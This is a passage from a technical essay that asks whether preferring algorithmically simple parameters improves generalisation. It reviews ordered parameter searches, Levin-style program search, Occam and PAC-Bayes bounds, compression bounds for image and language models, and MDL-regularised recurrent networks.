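The classifier differs from the plain networks in its structure, cost function and fitting method, so we can't attribute the result to the simplicity order. The researchers expected little benefit from the order on this task, because they had chosen nearly all the automata and all the starting rows at random. (Their formula for fitting the patterns also sums over the test set, which may be a slip.) In a related task, the classifier had to identify the starting row rather than the automaton, and it reached 95.5% against 60.1% for the best network. But for that task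 the researchers had built a table by running every 12-bit starting row through the same automata that generated the images, while the networks had only 200 training images.

The experiment most relevant to practical machine learning used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues converted the images to black and white, then shuffled 30% of the pixels in 40% of the training images. They trained ten networks of increasing depth, with and without weights on the images. For each digit, the half of the images with the lowest BDM got a weight of 2, the next quarter got 0.5, and the most complex quarter got 0.01.

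The weighted networks were more accurate, including on the undamaged test images, and their advantage grew with depth. For a network with four hidden layers, the advantage was largest when 70% of the images were damaged and 40% of the pixels in each were shuffled.

This result is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't show anything about simple parameters, because nobody measured the complexity of the networks' weights. Shuffling pixels makes an image irregular, so images with a high BDM were more likely to be damaged, and the weighting removed most of their influence. The only link between simpler data and simpler weights is the upper bound on the complexity of trained weights, which includes the complexity of the training data. Simpler data lower this upper bound, but that doesn't guarantee simpler weights. The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The reported weighting scheme was the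 best of various schemes tried on the validation set, and other regularisers were left out to make the effect easier to see.

### Programs that write the weights

Schmidhuber's method searches for a program that prints the parameters, so each solution comes with a description whose length is an upper bound on K, up to a constant. It uses neither CTM nor BDM. Schmidhuber introduced it in *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1995) and extended it in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). In the later paper, he claimed that on certain toy problems where the search is feasible, the method could generalise in ways that earlier neural network algorithms could not.

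Trying programs strictly in order of length would not work, because some programs never halt. The method is therefore based on Levin search, a procedure that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length l runs for 2^(i−l) steps, so a program that is one bit longer gets half as much time. Each new phase doubles the time for every program and adds longer programs. A program of length l that needs t steps succeeds at around phase l + log₂ t, so the search finds short, fast programs first.

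*Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) replicated the main experiments. The network is a single linear unit with 100 inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the first task, the output should be the number of inputs that are 1, so every weight must be 1. The search uses only three training examples.

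The programs run on a simple machine with 13 instructions. Each program is a list of whole numbers, and the same number can be an instruction, an address or a value, depending on how the machine reads it. This four-number program solves the task:

| Address | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | OUTPUT: write a value as the next weight |
| 1 | 0 | The value is the content of address 0 |
| 2 | 2 | JUMP |
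| 3 | 0 | Continue from address 0 |

Address 0 contains the number 1, so the machine writes 1 as the first weight. It then jumps back to the start and writes 1 as the second weight, and so on. After 100 weights, it tries to write one more and halts with an error at step 201.

The search ran 74 programs. Two of them, the one above and a variant that reads the 1 from address 1 instead, fitted all three examples. Both were right on all the test inputs.

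Three examples are far too few for least squares, because they give three equations for 100 unknown weights. The weights that fit perfectly form a 97-dimensional space, and almost all of them give wrong counts on new examples. Piepenbrock and Brugman didn't run least squares for comparison, but we can work out a typical case. Suppose each training example has 50 inputs on, and any two have 25 of these in common. In the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, each input's weight is 0.5 times the number of training examples in which it is on. (Gradient descent also ends up there if all weights start at zero.) For a training example, the output is 0.5 × (50 + 25 + 25) = 50, which is correct. For a new example with 50 inputs on, 25 of them shared with each training example, the output is 0.5 × 75 = 37.5, which is 12.5 too low.

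Program search clearly generalises better than this, but other assumptions would too. If we had assumed that all weights are equal, the model would have had one parameter, and a single example would have been enough. The advantage of program search is that nobody has to specify in advance which pattern the weights follow.

The second task shows this advantage. The output should be the sum of the positions of the inputs that are on, so weight i must equal i. The search found a program of eight numbers, 7 1 8 −1 1 −1 2 2. It reserves a memory cell, adds 1 to the cell, writes the result as the next weight, and jumps back to the addition. Piepenbrock and Brugman ran 34,341 programs, and only this one fitted the three examples. It was also right on the test inputs. A wrong program was unlikely to fit by luck, because picking one program out of 34,341 takes about 15 bits, while three such sums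 carry about 31 bits if each input is on half the time.

They differed from Schmidhuber in a few details. He sampled programs at random, while they went through them systematically, and they allowed ten memory cells instead of 1,000 to keep the search small.

### How the language changes the search

As in Schmidhuber's original experiments, Piepenbrock and Brugman repeated the second task with a slightly different set of instructions, in which the output instruction needs an extra number to specify which weight to write. The shortest solution grew from eight numbers to nine, and the search ran 227,417 programs instead of 34,341. The invariance theorem allows for a small constant difference in program length, but that difference multiplies the number of programs the search runs, here by almost seven.

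The online project cybertronai, which re-creates older experiments, gives a more extreme example. In its *levin-add-positions*, the language has only six instructions, one of which loads the current position, and the machine runs the program once for each input. After trying 58 programs, the search found a three-instruction solution that was correct on all 200 new inputs. Piepenbrock and Brugman's search had needed 16,733 programs to reach a solution, or 69,349 with the other instruction set. The task was much easier in cybertronai's version because the language already provided most of the solution.

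The counting task in cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs* shows how Levin search balances length against time. The search looks for a program that reads the inputs and counts them, rather than one that writes weights. The solution is 15 bits long and needs 402 steps, so it runs out of time in phase 23, where it gets 2⁸ = 256 steps, and succeeds in phase 24, where it gets 512. By then the search has run programs 770,603 times, including repeats, which takes about a second on a laptop. The solution was also right on all 200 test inputs, but this result is evidence more about simple functions than about simple parameter strings.

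### Weights from a few frequencies

Most changes to a program break it or change its output completely. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later used a smoother description of a network's weights. They arranged the weights in a grid and described the grid as a sum of waves, as image compression does. The search tries values for the waves' coefficients, starting with the lowest frequencies. With one coefficient, all weights are equal; with a few, they change gradually across the grid. With as many coefficients as weights, any grid is possible, up to the precision of the coefficients.

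The search starts with small networks, few bits and few coefficients, and gradually raises the limits on all three. At each stage it tries every possible string of bits for the coefficients. It stops at the first network that performs the task.

One standard task is balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the network received the speeds of the cart and the pole as inputs, the search found a solution after eight tries, with two coefficients of one bit each. With two poles, it needed 773,070 tries and 16 bits, or 1,229,012 tries and 17 bits without the speeds. A network counted as successful if it balanced the poles for 100,000 time steps. There was no separate test, so these results show how many tries the search needed, not whether the networks overfit.

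A maze task came closer to a test of generalisation. The network sees a signal at the start of a corridor and has to remember it until the end, where the signal tells it which way to turn. Koutník and colleagues searched for networks that could do this in a corridor of length 5, then tested them at lengths 50 and 1,000. They report the two solutions with the shortest descriptions:

| Neurons | Weights | Description | Length 5 | Length 50 | Length 1,000 |
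|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77 | 19 bits | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | 32 | 21 bits | Solved | Failed | Failed |

Only the network with more weights generalised, and it had the shorter description, as the simplicity hypothesis predicts. Choosing the network with fewer parameters would have been a mistake. But this compares only two networks, and their descriptions differ by just two bits.

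A search that tries simple parameters first can stop too early. In the ball-throwing task, a network with four bits of coefficients threw the ball 4.1 metres, and one with nine bits threw it 9.3 metres, close to the optimum of 10.2. A search that accepted any throw above four metres would have stopped at the four-bit network.

Koutník and colleagues also checked whether the wave description itself made the search easier. They used the single-pole task, which uses a network with six weights, and drew 100 random candidates per run. Drawing the weights directly, they found a solution in 24% of runs. With two or three coefficients, they succeeded in more than 90%. With one coefficient they never succeeded, because it makes all the weights equal, and equal weights cannot balance the pole. With five or six coefficients, they did worse than with direct weights.

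So the wave description helped only when it reduced the number of parameters. In this experiment, simplicity means few coefficients, and its benefit is hard to distinguish from the ordinary advantage of a smaller search space. The same is true of the low precision of the coefficients in the other tasks, which also shrinks the search space. For pole balancing without the speeds, for instance, the solution had five coefficients for five weights, and an exhaustive search was possible only because the coefficients used 17 bits in total.

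### Small problems with simple answers

All these searches are exhaustive, so they only work when the answer has a very short description. In the 2020 replication, the count rose from 74 programs of four numbers to 34,341 programs of eight, or by a factor of between four and five for each extra number. At that rate, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ programs of 100 numbers. A linear unit with 100 irregular weights would need a program of about 100 numbers, so the search could never reach it.

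The targets were also simple in the codes the researchers used. The regression had coefficients with repeating binary digits, the differential equations had parameters 5 and 1, and the linear unit had weights that were all equal or increased by one. If a target is equally likely to be anywhere in a list, a search in any order checks half the list on average, so the 32-fold and 6-fold gains depend entirely on where these targets happened to be. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the best parameters are simple is a strong assumption, and that their search may be slower than a random one on a large class of problems.

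The control tasks are better evidence on this point because nobody chose the weights in advance. The searches found some successful controllers that can be described in a few bits. However, Koutník and colleagues picked problems already known to be solvable by small networks.

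## What does theory guarantee for a model with simple parameters?

The searches described so far succeeded on problems with simple answers. A theoretical guarantee applies whether or not the answer is simple. It limits the generalisation gap of any model whose parameters have a short description in a code that was fixed before anyone saw the data.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the n training examples are drawn independently from the same source as new examples, and the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. For a single candidate chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the true error (the expected error on new data) exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples, the true error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the training error by more than 0.039.

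A search chooses its candidate after looking at the data, so this isn't enough. The two-parameter regression in the ordered-search experiments had 65,281 candidates. If each one has a 5% chance of looking too good by more than 0.039, we should expect up to 3,264 of them to do so, and a search for low training error tends to pick exactly those. We therefore need a statement that covers all the candidates at once:

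1. Before seeing the data, give each candidate h a weight w(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Allow candidate h a failure probability of δw(h), where δ is the total risk we accept. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δw(h) gives t = √[(ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].
3. Add up the failure probabilities. The chance that any candidate at all exceeds its own t is at most δ.

A code supplies the weights. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a stream of coin tosses starts with a given codeword of L bits with probability 2^(−L), and it can't start with two different codewords. The numbers 2^(−L) therefore add up to at most 1, and we can use them as weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate then satisfies

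true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This is the Occam bound. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved the original version in 1987 for hypotheses that fit every training example. A hypothesis with a true error above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Summing over hypotheses as before gives a true error of at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. This bound has no square root, so it improves faster with more data.

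Both versions depend mainly on the number of description bits per example. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, we need about 35 examples for each bit of the description, or about 7 if the fit is exact (plus a few more for δ). The ninth-degree polynomial through ten points took 60 bits to describe, or six bits per example, so neither version gives a useful guarantee for it.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes how to get a bound without computing K. One trains a model with any method, measures its training error, and takes L to be the size of the stored file plus a small number of extra bits to mark where the file ends. The bound still holds if the file format is wasteful, but it is looser.

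CTM values are also valid code lengths, whether or not they approximate K, because they come from probabilities that add up to 1. BDM values are not always valid code lengths. For a million 12-bit weights, they never exceed about 186,000 bits, but no code can give all 2^12,000,000 possible strings codewords that short, so a bound that used these BDM values as L would be wrong.

### How much the ordering adds

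For the 65,281 candidates, let n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. If all candidates have equal weight, each takes log₂ 65,281, or about 16, bits to specify, and the bound on the gap is 0.084.

Now each pair's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its position in the list sorted by BDM. The correct pair was at position 1,026, so its weight is 1/(1,026 × 11.66), where 11.66 makes the weights add up to 1. This weight corresponds to 13.5 bits and gives a gap of 0.079.

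So the ordering improves the guarantee by only 0.005. Most of the protection comes from the coarse grid, since 8-bit parameters leave few candidates to choose from. The ordering also weakens the guarantee for later candidates. Only about the first 5,600 get a better guarantee than they would without it, and the last one gets 0.091.

Other ways of turning simplicity into weights do no better here. The self-delimiting code for whole numbers used earlier takes 21 bits for 1,026, which gives 0.094. Using the correct pair's BDM of 44.3 bits directly as L gives 0.130. Rescaling the BDM weights to add up to 1 would save at most 3.4 bits, because the pair is only that far below the average, and would give 0.077 at best.

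The ordering matters more when there are many more candidates. The table still uses 1,000 examples, on the assumption that the chosen candidate is still at position 1,026.

| Parameters | Candidates | Gap, all weighted alike | Gap, weights 1/position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 8 bits each | 65,281 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Two, 32 bits each | 2⁶⁴ | 0.154 | 0.083 |
| A thousand, 8 bits each | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 1.67 | 0.096 |

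In the last row, equal weights give no guarantee, because the bound on the gap is above 1 and a loss between 0 and 1 can't have a gap that large. With the ordering, the guarantee is nearly as good as for two parameters. Here, simple parameters could in principle replace a limit on the number of parameters, but only if a candidate near the front of an extremely long list fits the data.

### Any order fixed in advance

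The derivation doesn't depend on the parameters being simple. If we had shuffled the 65,281 candidates before seeing the data, whichever one landed at position 1,026 would have had the same guarantee of 0.079. If someone wrote down 1,000 complicated models before collecting the data, say polynomials of degree 50 with irregular coefficients, their guaranteed gap would be 0.070, which is smaller than for the simple pairs. These polynomials would probably all fit badly, but the bound limits the gap, not the error itself.

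In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) describes how a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first presents the bound as a justification of Occam's razor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David then correct this, concluding that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound holds for any description language we choose independently of the training data.

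That condition is essential. After seeing the ten points from y = 0.5x plus noise, we could design a language in which a one-bit command produces the ninth-degree polynomial through them. The formula would then give a small gap, but it would not apply, because the weights would depend on the data.

Simplicity and small generalization gaps still often go together, because a set of hypotheses that all have short descriptions has to be small. There are at most 2^L codewords of length L. The bound is tighter when the set is smaller, and Sterkenburg observes that a small set of individually complicated hypotheses does just as well.

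He prefers to measure the simplicity of a whole class by its capacity, which is roughly the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Capacity can differ sharply from the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α, but there are sets of points of every size that they can label in every possible way if α is precise enough. If α were limited to eight bits, there would be only 256 curves. Much of the risk of overfitting therefore comes from the precision of α, which is included in a description length but not in a parameter count.

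### Two versions of the razor

If any order will do, preferring simple hypotheses may seem to make sense only when the truth is simple. Sterkenburg calls this an ontological commitment, an assumption about the world or the problem at hand. He contrasts it with a methodological principle, which recommends the preference because it helps us learn even without that assumption. The philosopher John Norton holds the first view. He thinks talk of simplicity stands in for specific background facts, and an ordering of curves is good only if it matches those facts.

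Sterkenburg defends the second view with an argument about means and ends, applied to structural risk minimisation. This method chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty taken from the bound. In our example, the penalty would be the square-root term for each candidate. The chosen candidate's true error is at most its training error plus its penalty. That sum is no larger than the best candidate's, and the best candidate's training error is at most its true error plus its penalty. The chosen candidate's true error therefore exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice the best candidate's penalty.

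For the 65,281 pairs with weights of 1/position, this loss is at most about 0.16 if the best pair is at position 1,026, and about 0.19 if it is last. With equal weights, it is at most 0.17 for every pair. The guarantee holds wherever the best pair is, so it doesn't assume that the best pair is simple. We can't always avoid choosing an order, because equal weights over an infinite list can't add up to 1, so some candidates have to get less weight than others.

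Sterkenburg's argument has two premises. The first is that we must trade fit for simplicity to have these guarantees for a very flexible class, and the second is that we should want the guarantees. He acknowledges that the first isn't fully proved, since another method, perhaps cross-validation, might have similar guarantees without an explicit penalty. The second is more controversial, because a guarantee relative to our chosen ordering may be of little use if we chose badly, and no-free-lunch theorems rule out an ordering that suits every problem.

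His argument seems sound for penalties in general, but it offers little support for algorithmically simple parameters. He defends simplicity in the sense of low class capacity. When every hypothesis forms its own class, as in a search through parameter strings, the capacities are all equal and only the weights given to the classes matter. This gives us good reason to fix some code in advance and penalize parameters by their code length. To prefer a code based on K over some other code, we need to assume something about the world, namely that parameters with a low K will fit this kind of problem well.

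### Exact fits that generalise

The bound guarantees a small gap when the code is short, but it doesn't imply a large gap when the code is long. For example, the irregular slope 0.51402… has a long code and predicts well. More surprisingly, large neural networks can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the experiments that made it puzzling why neural networks generalise. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of images with random ones. Common networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new ones. With the true labels, the same networks had low errors on both. So the networks are flexible enough to memorise noise, and their flexibility alone can't explain why they generalise when trained on true labels. Switching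 off several common regularisers made the networks only slightly worse.

When labels are noisy, a model that fits the training data exactly always has a gap between its training error and its true error. If even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new examples, such a model has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%, so its gap is at least 10 percentage points, however much data we collect. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap can't explain such cases. The model may still predict almost as well as the best possible classifier, in which case the gap comes from a misleadingly low training error rather than from bad predictions.

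Rearranging the exact-fit version of the Occam bound gives a minimum length L for the description of such a model. With 1,000 examples, a true error of at least 0.1 and δ = 0.05, L must be at least 140 bits, whatever code we fixed in advance. The required length grows in proportion to the number of examples. A model that fits noise exactly can't have parameters with a short code, even if it predicts well.

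Epstein (2023), in *Regression and Algorithmic Information Theory*, proved an upper limit on the complexity of the simplest exact fit. The limit is roughly the sum of K(yᵢ|xᵢ) over the examples, plus any information the data contain about which programs halt. For irregular labels, this sum also grows with the number of examples, so the existence of such a fit does not guarantee accurate predictions on new data.

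Bartlett and colleagues, working on linear models and simplified networks, give one explanation of how a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. In their account, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that makes the predictions and a spiky part that lets it pass through the noisy points. The spiky part makes the function more complex but does little harm, because it hardly changes the function between those points.

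This is also true of models other than neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* shows this with a degree-150 polynomial and a penalty on each coefficient that rises steeply with the degree of its term. The polynomial fits a simple curve to simple data, but it can also pass through points that are pure noise.

Sterkenburg and colleagues do not accept that such a preference explains why flexible models generalise. In their view, "simplicity" has become a name for whatever preference works, and no theorem connects an individual model's simplicity to generalisation as theorems do for the capacity of a model class. They discuss bounds based on the compressed size of a single model, but point out that these are tight only when the models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen weights.

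Once someone has trained a network and measured its compressed size, the bound holds without any assumption that the world is simple. However, the bound does not explain why real images allow a fit that is both good and compressible, and any explanation has to involve the structure of the data.

### Solomonoff's bound

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that combines all computable explanations of a sequence instead of picking one. Each explanation μ, a computable rule that assigns a probability to every next symbol, gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). He later proved that if the data really come from some such μ, the predictor's total error is finite. For sequences of bits,

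Σ E[(predicted probability − true probability)²] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2

where the sum runs over all time steps, without end.

The proof starts from the fact that μ is one of the explanations in the mixture, so the mixture gives any sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Encoding the data with the mixture therefore takes at most K(μ) more bits than encoding them with the true μ, however long the sequence is. Pinsker's inequality converts this bound on the extra bits into a bound on the squared errors.

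If the true source takes 100 bits to describe, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7, so the expected error can exceed 0.01 at no more than 3,465 steps, even in an infinite sequence. Unlike the Occam bound, this result doesn't require the examples to be independent.

The bound gives only indirect support to a search for simple parameters. The predictor keeps every explanation consistent with the data, including complex ones, and no algorithm can compute the predictor. The proof also works for any other weights, with ln(1/w(μ)) in place of K(μ) ln 2, so the simplicity weighting is again best only when the source is simple. Weights based on K do have one advantage over arbitrary weights, because by the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes the bound by only a constant.

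### The shortest network that fits a program's output

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, study simple parameter strings directly. They assume that a short program produced the labels without noise. They then prove that, among the neural networks that fit the training data exactly, the one with the shortest description is very likely to be right on new inputs.

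The programs handle whole numbers with additions, comparisons, if-statements and loops. The proof first translates such a program into a network, turning each statement into a few layers and each loop into one block of layers repeated many times. The code used to describe networks has a symbol for "repeat this k times", so a loop adds little to the description however often it runs. For a program with s statements and v variables whose values never exceed B, the network's description length is at most of order s³v² log B.

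The rest of the argument resembles that of Blumer and colleagues. The number of networks with descriptions up to a given length grows only exponentially with that length. Two networks that disagree on more than a fraction ε of the inputs agree on all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With enough examples, any two of these networks are therefore unlikely to agree on the training data but disagree on more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The translated program is one of these networks, and so is the shortest network that fits the data, because its description can't be longer than the translation's. The two therefore probably agree on all but at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

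The main example is testing for primes. The training data are n whole numbers drawn at random between 1 and N, each labeled prime or not prime. The shortest network that fits these labels is found without using the definition of a prime, and it is wrong about a new number with a probability of order (ln N)/n. But a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong for only about one in ln N numbers, so the guarantee improves on that only when n is well above (ln N)².

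The constants are also large. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, so s³v² is 107,811. If the theorem's unstated constant is 1, the theorem requires about 41 million examples to guarantee better accuracy than always answering "not prime" for numbers up to a million, which is far more examples than there are numbers. For numbers up to a trillion, it requires about 165 million examples, a tiny fraction of the numbers. The theorem is therefore informative only for very large N, though the shortest description may be far shorter than the limit used in the proof.

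The example also shows that a model with simple parameters can have many of them. Values in the program can reach N², and each loop repeats its block slightly more than N² times. If N is one million and the program has two nested loops, the translated network has more than 10²⁴ layers.

Chatterjee and Sudijono extend the theorem to noisy labels. If a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, a network can store the exceptions in extra layers. The shortest exact fit then has an error of order ρ plus a term of order 1/n, so fitting the wrong labels does limited damage.

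This is the most direct theoretical support for preferring simple parameter strings, but it assumes that the data come from a short program. It also doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent, and the paper's only general method for finding the shortest network is brute-force search.

### Compression bounds for real networks

An ordinary network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to write out, which is far too many for an Occam bound to be useful with 50,000 training images. The solution is to train networks that compress well. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) derives such a bound from a compression scheme, using its code lengths to define the prior.

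These results use an extension of the Occam bound called PAC-Bayes. Instead of a single hypothesis, it allows a distribution Q over good hypotheses, with prior weights P. In McAllester's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error under Q is at most the average training error plus

√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

Here KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from P, replaces L ln 2. If many nearby parameter settings work equally well, we don't need to specify which one we mean, and the bits this saves make the bound tighter. When Q puts all its weight on a single hypothesis, the term is again the length of that hypothesis's code.

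Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained much better bounds by limiting what training could change. They started from random weights θ₀ and set

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ contains all the network's weights, P is now a fixed random matrix, and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only w. They also rounded the entries of w to a few values, learned during training, and gave common values shorter codes. A pseudo-random generator can reproduce θ₀ and P, so the description needs little more than w.

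Suppose w has 1,000 entries, each with one of four equally common values. By their formula, encoding w takes 2,106 bits, of which 2,000 are for the entries and 106 are for the values and their frequencies. Marking the end takes 22 more bits, and the Occam bound for 50,000 images then guarantees a gap of at most 0.12.

The table gives their upper limits on the error for five sets of images, along with the 2018 results and the error of random guessing. All figures are percentages.

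| Images | Random guessing | 2018 bound | 2022 bound, prior fixed in advance | 2022 bound, prior trained on some of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The best-known figure is the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The bound is valid, but simplicity explains little of it. The researchers trained the prior on one part of the training data and computed the bound on the rest. The trained prior is already a good classifier, so describing the network takes few further bits. Lotfi and colleagues point out that testing such a prior on the remaining data, in effect using that data as a validation set, gives a guarantee about as good.

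For that reason, they regard the bounds with a prior fixed in advance as more informative about why networks generalise. For CIFAR-10, that bound on the error rate is 58.2%. This is far better than guessing, so a short description guarantees that the network has learned something. But good networks misclassify well under 10% of these images, so the bound leaves most of their accuracy unexplained.

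The bounds also apply to networks that the researchers trained to be compressible. Whether code length tracks the gap in ordinary networks is a separate, experimental question. The short codes came from adjusting few numbers at low precision. The method uses no patterns in w beyond how often each value occurs, so it provides no separate evidence for algorithmic simplicity.

### Language models

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, raise two further difficulties. Tokens in the same text are not independent, and the usual loss, the number of bits needed to encode the next token, has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. One way to limit the loss is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. With 50,000 possible tokens and a 10% share, the loss on any token is at most about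 18.9 bits.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that work by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues between 2023 and 2025 gave meaningful generalization bounds for models with billions of parameters. Some of these bounds become tighter as the models grow. *Larger Language Models Provably Generalize Better* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) connects them to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its size and training data increase.

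A rough calculation shows why such bounds are possible. Suppose a model has a billion parameters at four bits each and is trained on 20 billion tokens, which we treat as independent. With losses of up to 18.9 bits, the Occam bound limits the generalization gap to 5.0 bits per token. Random guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so the bound is meaningful if the training loss is below about 10 bits.

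This guarantee doesn't require any pattern in the parameters. Four-bit precision is enough to bring the model's description down to one bit for every five tokens of training data. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, this simple bound doesn't improve as the model grows. Tighter bounds for larger models therefore have to come from parameters that need fewer bits each, or from a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's.

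## Does penalising description length beat ordinary regularisation in neural networks?

The Occam bound applies to any network with a short code, no matter how it was found. A description-length penalty adds the code length to the training objective. Ordinary regularisation penalises the size of the weights instead. L2 regularisation (weight decay) penalises their squares, as ridge regression does, and L1 penalises their absolute values. On small tasks with exact rules, penalising description length has mostly worked better than either. The evidence for larger networks is thin, largely because code length is hard to minimise.

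### Noise and flat minima

The idea of penalising the information in the weights dates from the early 1990s. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training examples. They controlled this information by adding Gaussian noise to each weight. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise needs few digits, so it takes few bits to describe. Training adjusts both the weights and their noise levels to balance the expected squared error against the number of bits.

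The number of bits is the KL term from PAC-Bayes, the distance between the noisy weight and a prior distribution. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight of 0.5 then takes 2.8 bits with a noise level of 0.1 and 6.1 bits with a noise level of 0.01. But a weight of 0.51402… takes only 0.01 bits more than 0.5 at the same noise level. This code measures how precisely we have to state a weight, but not whether its digits follow a simple pattern.

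Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), reached a similar penalty without choosing a prior. They looked for a large box in weight space within which the training error hardly changes. The wider the box is along a weight's axis, the fewer digits that weight needs, so the description length is minus the sum of the logarithms of the box's half-widths. They added λ times this length to the training error and minimised the total by gradient descent, which took computation of the same order as ordinary training.

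In one test, the network had to decide whether a point's x-coordinate was above zero, using 200 noisy examples. The lowest possible error was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks exceeded this minimum by 1.22 percentage points on average, and ten networks with the flatness penalty exceeded it by 0.08. The penalty left a single active hidden unit, with a weight of 30 or −30 from the x-coordinate. Weight decay would penalise such a large weight heavily, but the weight takes few bits to describe because its exact value hardly matters. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compared their method with weight decay only on predictions of the German stock index, where they report results up to 63% better than the best competitor. One of those tests had only 24 training examples.

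*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) later extended the noisy-weight approach from a few simple designs to most kinds of network.

### Recurrent networks with short codes

Lan, Geyer and colleagues, in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), used a code that does reward simple digits. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries some values over from each step to the next. The code records the number of units, then each unit's activation function, outgoing connections and bias (a constant input). Simpler activation functions take fewer bits. A linear unit adds none for its function, a sigmoid adds four and a step function eight. For each connection, the code records a target, a weight and one bit to show whether it carries a value over to the next step.

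The code represents each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by self-delimiting codes for the numerator and denominator. The table compares the approximate code length with the L2 penalty for four weights.

| Weight | As a fraction | Squared weight | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.51402 | 25,701/50,000 | 0.264 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 0.0005 | 57 |

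The L2 penalty is lowest for 0.02234, which takes almost five times as many bits to encode as 0.1. However, the code does not capture relations between weights, so a thousand weights that all equal 1/2 take about 7,000 bits.

Lan and colleagues minimised the length of a two-part code for the network and the training data, using a genetic algorithm on 250 separate populations, or "islands", of 500 networks each. For 25,000 generations, the algorithm repeatedly picks two networks at random and replaces the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. A mutation can add or remove a unit or connection, change an activation function, or change a numerator, denominator or sign.

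Most of the tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In aⁿbⁿ, for example, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After each symbol, the network gives a probability for every possible next symbol. Lan and colleagues trained on 500 strings, the longest with 22 a's, and tested on strings with up to about 1,000 more a's than that. The network they found has one hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. Because the network is small, they could prove that its probabilities are right to within one in a million for strings of any length.

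The comparison covered 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks, with and without L1 and L2 penalties. On aⁿbⁿ, the best of these predicted 99.8% of the predictable symbols correctly, against 100% for the MDL network. The difference was larger for binary addition. After training on all pairs of numbers up to 20, the MDL network added every new pair correctly, while the best standard network got 79.4% of the digits right.

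MDL did worse in some cases with little data. With 100 strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 99.8% for the best standard network. With 500 strings, MDL's accuracy rose to 99.9%. Lan and colleagues blame the search algorithm for the remaining errors on this task.

The standard networks also differed from the MDL networks in their activation functions and training method, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. A further experiment on aⁿbⁿ isolates it by using the same genetic algorithm and changing only the objective. The errors are in bits per symbol.

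| Objective | Training error | Test error | Hidden units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network bits only | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Data bits only | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| Data bits + L1 | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
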